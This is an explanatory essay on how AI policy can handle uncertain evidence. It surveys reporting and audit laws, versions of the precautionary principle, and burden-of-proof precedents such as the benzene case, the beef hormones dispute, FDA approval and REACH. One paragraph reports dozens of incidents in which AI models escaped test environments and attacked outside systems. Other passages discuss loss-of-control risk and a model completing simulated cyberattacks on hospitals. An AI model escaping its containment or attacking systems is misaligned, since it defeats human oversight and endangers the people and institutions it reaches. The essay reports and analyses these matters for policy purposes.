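The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. According to Casper and colleagues, who criticise the article, it also called for a registry and incident reporting but did not say what regulators should do about them. Lofgren and Eshoo opposed SB 1047 but welcomed its public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections.

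More evidence helps policymakers only if it is credible and bears on a decision that someone can make. Its credibility depends on how researchers obtained it and who checked it. Active Site ran a careful laboratory trial, but the models it tested were already out of date when policymakers read the results. The Kimi K3 tests were timely, but the testers stated no score at which the government would consider a restriction. A reporting law can fail if companies file unreliable results or if nobody has decided what a bad result would change.

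### Laws that make developers produce evidence

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared the laws of seven jurisdictions with their 15 goals. The European Union had fully met nine. The United States and the United Kingdom had each met one, by setting up a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also request information from developers, so it doesn't have to rely on what they choose to publish. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these duties.

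Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after his veto. The law requires certain developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, called a safety framework, and to report serious safety incidents. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. The approach is meant to help policymakers avoid having to choose between acting too early and waiting too long. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened the bill by removing safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them.

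New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The laws were at different stages in December 2026:

| Law | What developers have to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Evaluate the most capable models, report serious incidents, answer information requests | In force |
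| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties | Passed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual audits | Passed, audits start in 2028 |

A company that has to report or publish its results can still choose a test that is too easy to reveal danger. Audits address this weakness because an independent auditor can ask whether the test would have caught a dangerous model.

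According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that create a compulsory register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential scheme. Auditors may not take on work if a financial or personal interest would be likely to affect their judgment. Developers do not need an audit to do business in California, though having one may reduce their legal liability.

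In November 2026, four experts Newsom had appointed recommended going much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and use. They would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. These proposals would produce more evidence, but others would restrict developers directly by letting the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design new AI.

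The experts were responding to dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems, the kind of evidence that Lofgren had found missing in 2024. Opponents of SB 53 could still see the recommendations as the slide towards stricter rules that they feared. The recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them before 7 December.

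The experts also suggested that state officials assign auditors to companies, instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers they want to keep working with. A developer that picks and pays its auditor still has some control over the evidence.

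## What does the precautionary principle ask for when evidence is missing?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require protection against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. The idea comes from German environmental law of the 1970s, and the main argument for it is based on past mistakes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded a possible harm because nobody had proved what caused it. By the time scientists had shown that asbestos causes lung disease, for example, it was too late to prevent severe damage.

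Some versions of the precautionary principle require something like proof from developers that their models are safe, but others don't. Critics of AI regulation sometimes describe the principle itself as a demand for such proof.

### Three versions of the principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

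On one common reading, the precautionary principle rules out treating a lack of proof of harm as sufficient reason to reject a precaution, but it does not require any particular measure. Suppose a regulator applied this rule to AI and proposed three months of staged access for a new model. The developer could not defeat the proposal just by saying that nobody had proved the model would help attackers, but it could still argue that staged access would not work or would cost too much.

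The Wingspread statement of 1998 is more demanding. The Science and Environmental Health Network, an American environmental group, brought together about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists to write it. They wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. The activity's proponent should bear the burden of proof, and the people the activity might affect should have a say. Decision-makers must also examine the full range of alternatives, including no action.

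The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) is closer to a manual. Officials start with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible. If it gives reasonable grounds for concern but cannot settle how large the risk is, politicians decide whether to act. They may decide to do nothing. Any measure they adopt should be:

- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
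- non-discriminatory, so that it treats comparable cases alike
- consistent with measures already in place for similar risks
- based on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and not acting
- open to review as new evidence arrives
- able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence

The European Commission also warns against aiming for zero risk and tells officials to consider less restrictive measures that would protect people equally well. It gives public health more weight than economic considerations, so it does not expect officials to decide on financial grounds alone.

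### Which versions shift the burden of proof?

Only the Wingspread statement shifts the burden of proof as a general rule. Rio's Principle 15 does not mention the burden of proof. The Commission allows lawmakers to place it on a producer in particular cases, but rejects this as a general principle. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary of the Commission's document, consumers and their associations usually have to show that a product on the market is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, because companies need approval before selling them.

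According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. The objection that it demands proof of safety therefore applies to only one version of it.

Even that version only requires the proponent to prove safety to some threshold. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people often assume that a reversed burden means proving safety with absolute certainty, which nobody could do. How demanding this version is depends largely on the standard of proof, which the Wingspread statement does not give.

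The Commission's wording also blurs the difference between the burden of proof and the burden of production. A government could require a developer to pay for a trial, but the government would still have to prove the case for a restriction. If the trial was inconclusive, the developer could release the model. Under the EU's approval system for medicines, the company has both burdens, so an inconclusive trial keeps the product off the market. Active Site's laboratory trial was compatible with both no uplift and a near doubling, so the model could be released under the first arrangement but not under the second.

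### A damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson showed that different versions of the principle share a structure with three parts. The damage condition describes the harm in question. The knowledge condition states how much evidence there must be that the activity could cause it. If both conditions hold, the principle prescribes a remedy:

damage condition and knowledge condition → remedy.

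| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No postponing of cost-effective measures because of uncertainty |
| Wingspread | Harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
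| European Commission | Effects that may breach the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | A proportionate measure that officials review, or no measure |

A government could fill in the three parts for an open-weight model like this:

- **Damage condition:** someone uses the model to put many hospitals' computers out of action at once.
- **Knowledge condition:** independent testers see the model complete a realistic simulated attack on a network at least once in ten attempts.
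- **Remedy:** the developer gives security firms access for three months before it publishes the weights.

Kimi K3 would have met this knowledge condition because it completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts. It would not have met the condition if the government had required five successes.

The knowledge condition is therefore a justification test, and a precautionary measure can fail it. As with any such test, failing it doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time on average has about a 35% chance of failing all ten of ten attempts, in which case the remedy isn't triggered. With 30 attempts, that chance falls to about 4%.

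All three versions require more than the mere possibility of harm. The Wingspread statement has the loosest wording, but even it requires that the activity raise a threat. One participant, quoted in IATP's *The Precautionary Principle*, described the trigger as a "reasonable suspicion" that something bad might happen. A reasonable suspicion needs some support, though less than a scientific finding does.

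If nobody has tested a model, the knowledge condition may fail for lack of evidence. The European Commission partly solves this problem by treating research as a possible precautionary measure. Officials can fund a study or warn the public on weaker grounds than they would need for a ban. Alan Randall, an economist who developed a similar three-part rule, went further and argued that a remedy should require less evidence if it is likely to produce new evidence. By that reasoning, staged access requires less evidence than withholding a model entirely, because the first customers can report what they find.

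The philosopher Per Sandin described the principle along four dimensions. Three of them (threat, uncertainty and action) correspond to Manson's parts. The fourth is command, meaning whether the action is required or only permitted. Two governments could agree about the threat, how uncertain it is and what action would address it, but still disagree about whether they had a duty to act.

### Would any imagined catastrophe qualify?

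People can imagine almost anything leading to a catastrophe. If imagining one were enough to invoke the precautionary principle, opponents of a model could always invoke it, whatever the tests had found.

This objection is correct about some versions of the principle. In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson described a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome worse than a fixed limit. Releasing a powerful model carries a tiny chance of catastrophe, so the rule excludes release. But withholding the model also carries some chance of catastrophe, because defenders might miss a flaw that it would have found. Taken literally, the rule could exclude every option a government has.

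Defenders of the principle respond by tightening the knowledge condition. The philosopher David Resnik says people should take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plausible threat needs support from scientific arguments, such as a precedent, an analogy with known cases or a good fit with what scientists already know. A plausible threat need not be probable, and Resnik accepts that people may think it almost certain not to happen.

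A plausibility requirement works well for some AI risks. Cyberattacks have a precedent and a known mechanism, since attackers already exploit software flaws and models have already found new ones. People disagree much more about loss of control over AI systems. Concordia AI and Z.AI left that risk out of their open-weight framework for lack of substantial evidence, but other researchers find it plausible on theoretical grounds. The requirement excludes fantasies, but it can't settle a dispute over what makes a theory credible.

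The European Commission tells officials to take account of the views of a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and reputable. This prevents a majority from dismissing an early warning just because it is unpopular. But one side can nearly always find a credible scientist to cite, so officials need to weigh the scientists' arguments as well as their credentials.

*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner, 2004) makes the broader complaint that every version of the principle, including the Wingspread statement, is vague and ambiguous. This is a fair criticism of the official wording, since "threat" and "precautionary measures" could mean almost anything. But a government can choose more exact conditions, as in the hospital example, and then people can argue about those.

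### Does the principle forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to the precautionary principle. He considered a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Regulation also creates risks, so this version forbids both regulating and not regulating. Sunstein concluded that it paralyses anyone who tries to follow it.

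His argument applies to AI models that are good at cybersecurity, because they help both attackers and defenders. A rule that forbids every possible risk to a hospital's patients forbids both releasing such a model and withholding it.

Randall replied that Sunstein had picked an unusual version of the principle, that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are seldom equal. Defenders support the last claim with histories of hazards such as asbestos, where ignoring the warnings did great damage. But these histories are collections of such cases, so they can't show how often the risks are unequal in general.

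Randall's first point is enough to show that the official versions don't lead to complete paralysis, because the Commission requires officials to compare the consequences of action and inaction, and the Wingspread statement requires them to examine alternatives. His second point is less certain for AI. Publishing weights is irreversible, unlike a three-month delay, which favours delay. However, an attack that defenders could have prevented with the weights during those three months is also irreversible for the victims.

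Sunstein also objected to weaker versions such as Rio's, which he thought trivial because everyone already agrees that governments needn't wait for absolute proof. The history of regulation suggests otherwise. The doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence" used a version of the argument that Rio's rule excludes. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that the weak version limits how governments may decide. If a method requires numerical probabilities that nobody has, a government using it can't act, so it needs another method.

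### Peterson's charge of incoherence

In 2006 Peterson claimed to prove that every serious version of the precautionary principle is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions of rational choice, and argued that people should give it up as a decision rule.

Suppose a rule requires developers always to choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe. Releasing a medical model would save thousands of lives and carry a 1.001 in a billion chance of catastrophe, while withholding it would save nobody and carry a 1 in a billion chance. The rule requires the developer to withhold the model. This is inconsistent with most people's view that a large enough benefit can make up for a small enough increase in risk.

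Randall replies that Peterson assumed too much knowledge, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this reply. Peterson's proof requires decision-makers to list all possible outcomes, rank them and estimate at least their relative likelihood. Ordinary risk analysis works well in those conditions. Defenders of the precautionary principle want it for cases where people don't have that information.

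This answer only partly meets the objection. A government that used the principle because it lacked information would have to return to ordinary analysis when better information arrived, and the principle might not specify when to switch. The objection mostly does not apply to Rio's rule if that rule only excludes an argument, since such a rule does not rank options.

One proposal for decision-makers who lack probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option that minimizes how far they could fall short of the best they could have done. Which option counts as cautious can depend on the rule they use.

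Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, illustrated this with a dying lake. Adding a chemical might save the lake but would harm animals that drink the water, and scientists disagree about what the chemical would do. Hansson counts the harm to the animals as a loss of 5 and the loss of the lake as a loss of 12.

| Option | The chemical saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
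|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is then −12 rather than −17. Under minimax regret, they should add the chemical, because that could leave them at most 5 worse off than the alternative, while doing nothing could leave them 7 worse off. Telling people to be cautious therefore doesn't settle which option they should choose, even when everyone agrees about the possible outcomes and their values.

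Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, would use maximin only when four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes, those outcomes are realistic, and decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee. The last condition is often hard to meet for AI, because a society that could get new medicines from a model would care a great deal about losing them. A short delay in publishing weights comes closer to meeting it, since most of the gains would still arrive a few months later.

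### Steel's test of proportionality

Steel tries to keep the principle while answering both Sunstein and the worry about imagined catastrophes. He starts from a general rule that uncertainty must not be a reason for failing to act against serious threats. Decision-makers then specify the harm, the evidence required and the precaution, and adjust the three until they are proportionate to one another.

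Proportionality requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that decision-makers should choose the least costly precaution they can consistently recommend.

To find a suitable version of the principle, Steel first sets a safety target and counts any failure to reach it as the harm. He then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is that no attack puts more than ten hospitals out of action, and the government is considering delaying the release of an open-weight model by three months.

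If the knowledge condition requires only that someone can conceive of the harm, the principle supports the delay, because attackers could conceivably use the model against hospitals. But it also counts against the delay, because defenders without the model could conceivably miss a flaw that leads to the same attack. The government therefore has to reject this condition because it is too weak.

Now suppose the principle requires evidence from tests. Testers have shown that the model can carry out such an attack, but nobody has comparable evidence that a three-month delay would cause one. The principle then recommends the delay without also recommending against it. If giving security firms early access would meet the target equally well at a lower cost, efficiency favours early access instead.

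Steel's method answers Sunstein here because the evidence is lopsided. If tests also showed that defenders needed the model to prevent large attacks, the principle would again count against the delay. The government could demand still stronger evidence, but at some point it would be using uncertainty as a reason for inaction, which Steel forbids. The only solution may then be a better remedy, such as early access for security firms. This can pass even when a delay for everyone fails, because it gives defenders the tool before attackers can download it.

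His method also requires somebody to choose a safety target. Efficiency means reaching that target as cheaply as possible, even if reaching it isn't worth the price. A government with a very strict target could therefore adopt a measure that costs more than the harm it prevents. The Commission's guidelines protect against this better because they also require officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing.

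### May governments act, or must they?

Lawyers have begun to apply the principle to AI, and Sandin's fourth dimension is now important in their arguments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) distinguishes a reading that permits governments to restrict a technology from one that requires them to address the threat.

On the permissive reading, a government may regulate without clear evidence of a particular risk, but it is not required to. Some philosophers call such a principle hollow, since people could comply with it without ever taking a precaution. It can still matter a great deal in law, because it can help a government that restricts a foreign company's product defend the restriction against a claim under a trade or investment treaty. Some courts and trade bodies have accepted this.

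On the mandatory reading, a government must respond when it knows of a plausible and serious threat. Druzin and colleagues favour this reading, arguing that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk of AI causing human extinction.

Under the permissive reading alone, a government could have either restricted Kimi K3 after the British and American tests or ignored the results. If the mandatory reading applied to risks of this kind, ignoring credible results would have breached the government's duty to respond. But it might have met that duty without withholding the model, by ordering more tests or helping hospitals repair their software.

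The legal case for the mandatory reading is open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact meaning remains unclear, and cite a scholar who thinks it covers only the environment under general international law. Their argument that AI meets the knowledge condition relies heavily on how many leading experts are worried. Expert concern is evidence and may be enough to require an investigation, but it is weaker support for restricting a particular model because it doesn't show what that model can do.

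John McGinnis, a legal scholar, argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risk is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle requires cost-effective measures, not a cost-benefit analysis. A cost-effective measure reaches a chosen goal at the lowest cost, whereas a cost-benefit analysis assesses whether the goal is worth its cost.

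They point out that Sunstein, whom McGinnis cites, supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. For these risks, Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety, provided that regulators achieve it in the least costly way. His objection to the strong version of the precautionary principle therefore doesn't extend to all precaution about AI.

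Druzin and colleagues go furthest on the burden of proof. They concede that reversing it lacks sufficient international support, but consider the reversal logical for AI because developers hold much of the information. That is a good reason to give developers the burden of producing evidence, but a weaker reason to make them lose whenever the evidence is inconclusive. They would also keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". Nobody fully understands the potential effects of any large model, so this standard would block the models defenders use as well as the models they fear.

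## How have courts and regulators outside AI divided the burden of proof?

Under some laws outside AI, a company may keep operating until officials prove the case against it. Under others, it can't sell a product until it has supplied evidence about the product or proved its own case.

### Benzene in American workplaces

Benzene is a liquid that companies use to make fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides. It damages the blood in large amounts. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, adopted an existing voluntary limit of 10 parts of benzene per million parts of air (10 ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day.

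By 1976, OSHA's research arm, NIOSH, considered it proven that benzene also causes leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. But nearly all the evidence came from people who had breathed far more than 10 ppm. Turkish shoemakers with high rates of leukaemia, for example, had worked in air with 150 to 650 ppm. A study of two Ohio factories found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, when 1.4 would have been expected. The researchers first reported that levels there had generally been between zero and 15 ppm, but an old survey of one factory had found levels well over 100 ppm.

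Only one study, by Dow Chemical, linked leukaemia to benzene levels below 10 ppm. Dow counted three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected. Chance alone would produce three or more such deaths in only about one in 870 studies of this size. Dow's researchers did not regard the result as proof, because the three workers had probably handled other carcinogens and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers who had breathed much more benzene.

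OSHA lowered the benzene limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm in February 1978 without estimating the risk at 10 ppm. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The U.S. Supreme Court later pointed out that this policy made it irrelevant whether there was any evidence of a leukaemia risk at 10 ppm. OSHA was arguing from ignorance, because it treated the lack of proof of safety as enough to justify the new limit. It expected the change to require $266 million of investment, about $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene.

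### Why the court struck down the limit

The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, challenged the limit, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce it. OSHA and a union federation appealed to the Supreme Court, which decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* in 1980. According to *The Benzene Case*, a law review article, Justice John Paul Stevens told one of the lawyers at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result."

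Stevens wrote the main opinion, ruling against OSHA. The law let OSHA set standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces, so he reasoned that the agency first had to find the workplaces unsafe. He also said that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people call driving a car unsafe. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

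Under this test, a risk to each worker as small as 1 in 1,000 can count as significant, but OSHA has to be more than 50% sure that the risk is significant. Suppose officials think there is a 40% chance that 10 ppm kills one worker in 100 and a 60% chance that it kills nobody. On average, they should expect four deaths per 1,000 workers, four times the rate in Stevens's example. OSHA would still fail the test, because it is only 40% sure that there is any risk.

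Stevens made the test easier to pass by allowing cautious assumptions. OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use an assumption that reputable scientists supported even if doing so might overprotect workers. It could assume, for instance, that half the dose carries half the risk, and estimate the danger at 10 ppm from deaths at much higher levels.

An industry witness had made such a calculation, testifying that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that comes to 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers. This is half the risk in Stevens's example, so OSHA might have been able to make its case with its opponents' own figure, but it dismissed the estimate and relied on its policy that no level was safe. Stevens complained that OSHA had never said whether it expected more deaths than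 this or considered two deaths significant.

He also made clear that the U.S. Supreme Court had not found benzene safe at 10 ppm, writing, "We express no opinion on what factual findings this record might support." OSHA's measure was unsupported because the agency had not made the finding the law required.

Only Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justice Potter Stewart joined the part of Stevens's opinion that set the "more likely than not" standard, according to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court decision. Justice Lewis Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk, but he would also have required the limit's costs to bear a reasonable relationship to its benefits. Justice William Rehnquist voted against the limit because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to decide how much safety was worth.

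The other four justices dissented. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that when scientists can't measure a risk, the test makes workers bear the burden of that uncertainty, although Congress had passed the law to protect them. Petrie (1981), in *The Supreme Court's New Occupational Health Standard for Benzene Exposure*, similarly objected that the court had demanded facts that scientists could not agree on or provide. This objection to the test is serious in general but weaker in the benzene case, where the industry's witness had produced an estimate.

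### Lighter measures without proof of significant risk

Stevens suggested that if OSHA set the limit at 5 ppm, it could still require monitoring and medical tests for workers exposed to less than that. The results would show whether the limit was too high, and doctors could move unusually sensitive workers away from benzene before it did permanent damage.

OSHA faced this choice again with dust in cottonseed oil mills. According to the Justice Department, OSHA did not find enough evidence that workers faced a significant risk which lower dust limits would substantially reduce. But the medical experts unanimously recommended regular health checks to protect the most sensitive workers and to find out how large the risk was. Not knowing the size of the risk strengthened the case for health checks, even though the case for lower dust limits had failed.

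The benzene case also raised the question of whether an agency must collect evidence that is easy to get. OSHA had banned skin contact with liquid benzene, although old studies disagreed about whether benzene passes through the skin. An expert testified that a simple test could settle the question. The appeals court ruled that OSHA should have had the test done before issuing the ban, which in effect gave the agency a burden of production. The Supreme Court did not decide whether OSHA had to do the test. It rejected the ban because OSHA had again failed to find a significant risk.

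### What did the delay cost?

OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit for a second time in 1987, according to its *Benzene* (1987). This time it had a risk assessment, which predicted ten deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, according to The Synergist's *More lessons from early warnings* (2016). That is ten times the risk in Stevens's example. OSHA stayed at 1 ppm because of what industry could feasibly achieve, although NIOSH had recommended 0.1 ppm. Workers therefore can't assume that benzene is safe below the legal limit, which is still 1 ppm according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

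In *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, researchers at Mount Sinai School of Medicine studied the effects of the delay in regulating benzene from 1978 to 1987. They estimated that about 9,600 workers had breathed between 1 and 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 had breathed more than 10 ppm, and calculated that exposures above 1 ppm in those years would eventually cause between 30 and 490 additional leukaemia deaths.

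OSHA's later figure provides a rough check. Suppose that ten deaths per 1,000 is the risk from 45 years at 1 ppm, that risk rises in proportion to dose and time, and that the 9,600 workers averaged 5 ppm for nine years. The extra 4 ppm would then kill about

9,600 × 4 × 0.01 × (9 / 45) ≈ 77 people.

This estimate is well within the researchers' range, but both assume that risk is proportional to dose. If small doses are less dangerous than that assumption implies, both estimates are too high.

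The Supreme Court can't be blamed for all of these deaths. The 370 workers who breathed more than 10 ppm were already above the old limit, so a stricter limit might not have helped them unless OSHA enforced it better. OSHA also took seven years after the ruling to produce a new limit. By the mid-1980s, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called it "undisputed that benzene poses significant health risks" in *In re United Steelworkers of America*, a case brought by a union. The delay also saved industry about $34 million a year in running costs, by OSHA's 1978 estimate, and postponed most of the required investment.

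The Mount Sinai researchers concluded that courts should beware of "facile cost-benefit arguments" and accept strong evidence of a health risk even if it is incomplete. Their advice about evidence fits the benzene case better than their warning about cost-benefit arguments, because Stevens had expressly left open whether OSHA must weigh costs against benefits. A year after the benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld OSHA's limit on cotton dust without requiring that weighing. Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it can therefore impose the most protective feasible limit.

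### Hormones in beef

The World Trade Organization (WTO) faced a similar dispute over food. Many American and Canadian farmers give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with any of six such hormones. The United States and Canada complained that the ban broke the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health.

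Under this agreement, governments can choose how much health protection they want, including more than international standards provide, but Article 5.1 requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment. One purpose of this rule is to stop governments from shielding their own farmers from competition and calling it a health measure.

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled against the ban in January 1998. It found that Europe's studies were relevant but too general. They showed that the hormones could cause cancer but did not cover the risk from residues in the meat of treated cattle. For one hormone, melengestrol acetate, Europe had supplied almost no evidence.

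One scientist estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would develop breast cancer, and that perhaps one of these cases would come from eating meat treated with oestrogen. The Appellate Body considered this single opinion insufficient because he had not based it on his own studies of the residues in such meat.

The ruling did not establish that hormone-treated beef was harmless, and it was less demanding than the benzene ruling in some respects. A government does not have to show that the risk exceeds any minimum size or put a number on it, and it can rely on a respected minority of scientists. It can also consider the risk that farmers will misuse the hormones, though Europe had not properly assessed it. However, a government cannot justify a ban just by pointing out that science can never completely exclude harm.

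The Appellate Body also corrected the lower panel on the burden of proof. The panel had placed it on Europe from the start because the ban was stricter than international standards. The Appellate Body ruled that the complaining countries must first present evidence that the ban breaks the agreement, and the defending government must then answer it. In practice, a government with no adequate risk assessment will find that evidence difficult to answer.

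Europe kept the ban, so in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to impose trade penalties worth $116.8 million a year.

### Temporary measures under Article 5.7

A government that lacks the evidence for a full risk assessment has another option. Article 5.7 of the same agreement lets it adopt a provisional measure if it meets four conditions:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
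2. The measure is based on the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment.
4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

Article 5.7 allows a government to act before it has proved its case, but requires it to try to obtain the missing evidence. The first two conditions determine whether the government may act, and the last two are meant to stop a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect.

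Europe wanted a permanent ban in 1998, so it did not rely on Article 5.7. It argued instead that the precautionary principle supported its position. The Appellate Body replied that Article 5.7 reflects that principle, but that the principle does not override the duty to base other measures on a risk assessment.

Two cases against Japan clarified the conditions. Japan required exporters of apples, cherries and other fruit to test their pest treatments separately on each variety. In 1999 the Appellate Body found that Japan had not reviewed this rule within a reasonable time, because almost four years had passed and the missing information would have been fairly easy to collect. In 2003 Japan lost a case about fire blight, a plant disease it feared imported apples would carry. The Appellate Body explained that Article 5.7 applies only if the evidence is too poor for an adequate risk assessment.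 Scientific uncertainty alone does not meet this condition, since scientists may have plenty of evidence and still be unable to exclude a risk completely.

Europe later used Article 5.7 itself. After commissioning new studies, it made its ban on one hormone permanent in 2003 and its bans on the other five provisional. A WTO panel ruled against these measures. The Appellate Body overturned that ruling in 2008, partly because two of the panel's scientific advisers had helped produce the international assessments that Europe disputed, but it did not decide whether the bans were legal. The two sides eventually settled much of the dispute by agreeing that Europe would let in more hormone-free American beef. The bans were still in place two decades after 2003, so a duty to review a provisional measure does not guarantee that it will be short.

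### Drug approval in the United States

Drug companies in the United States bear the burden of proof before they can sell a new medicine. A 1938 law already required them to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a company could usually start selling after 60 days if the FDA did not object, even if officials were just slow or unsure.

This nearly happened with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies outside the United States. An American company applied to sell it in 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly telling the company that its application was incomplete.

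Since Congress changed the default in 1962, a company has needed the FDA's approval before selling a drug, so it can't sell the drug if the evidence is insufficient. The company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". It does not have to prove that the drug is harmless, because the FDA weighs side effects against benefits.

The FDA traditionally expected two successful trials. Suppose each trial has an 80% chance of success if the drug works and a 2.5% chance if it doesn't. Requiring one success would let through 1 in 40 useless drugs and reject 20% of effective ones. Requiring two would let through 1 in 1,600 useless drugs but reject 36% of effective ones, unless the company tries again. Raising the standard of proof therefore reduces false approvals but increases false rejections.

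Patients can die when the approval process delays a useful drug. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the new law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though others replied that the decline had started earlier. Officials may also be too cautious because the victims of a bad drug are easier to identify than the patients who would have lived if a good one had arrived sooner.

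Approved drugs can still be dangerous. By the rule of three, if none of 3,000 trial patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA can also approve some drugs for serious conditions on weaker evidence if the company carries out further trials. This accelerated approval is nearly the reverse of Article 5.7, since it provisionally permits a product instead of restricting one. It can also last too long. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, this way in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023.

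### "No data, no market"

Before the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007, companies could keep selling around 100,000 older chemicals without testing them, and officials had to investigate any that worried them. Officials selected only 141 for full assessment, and the lack of data helped keep unstudied chemicals on the market.

Article 5 of REACH is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply information about its hazards. The more it makes or imports, the more information it must provide. From ten tonnes a year, it must also assess whether people can use the chemical safely.

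The slogan refers to data, though, not proof of safety. When a company registers a chemical, the agency checks that the file is complete but does not certify that the chemical is safe. Governments that then want to restrict it generally have to show that it poses an unacceptable risk. Registration therefore gives companies the burden of production and leaves most of the burden of proof with officials.

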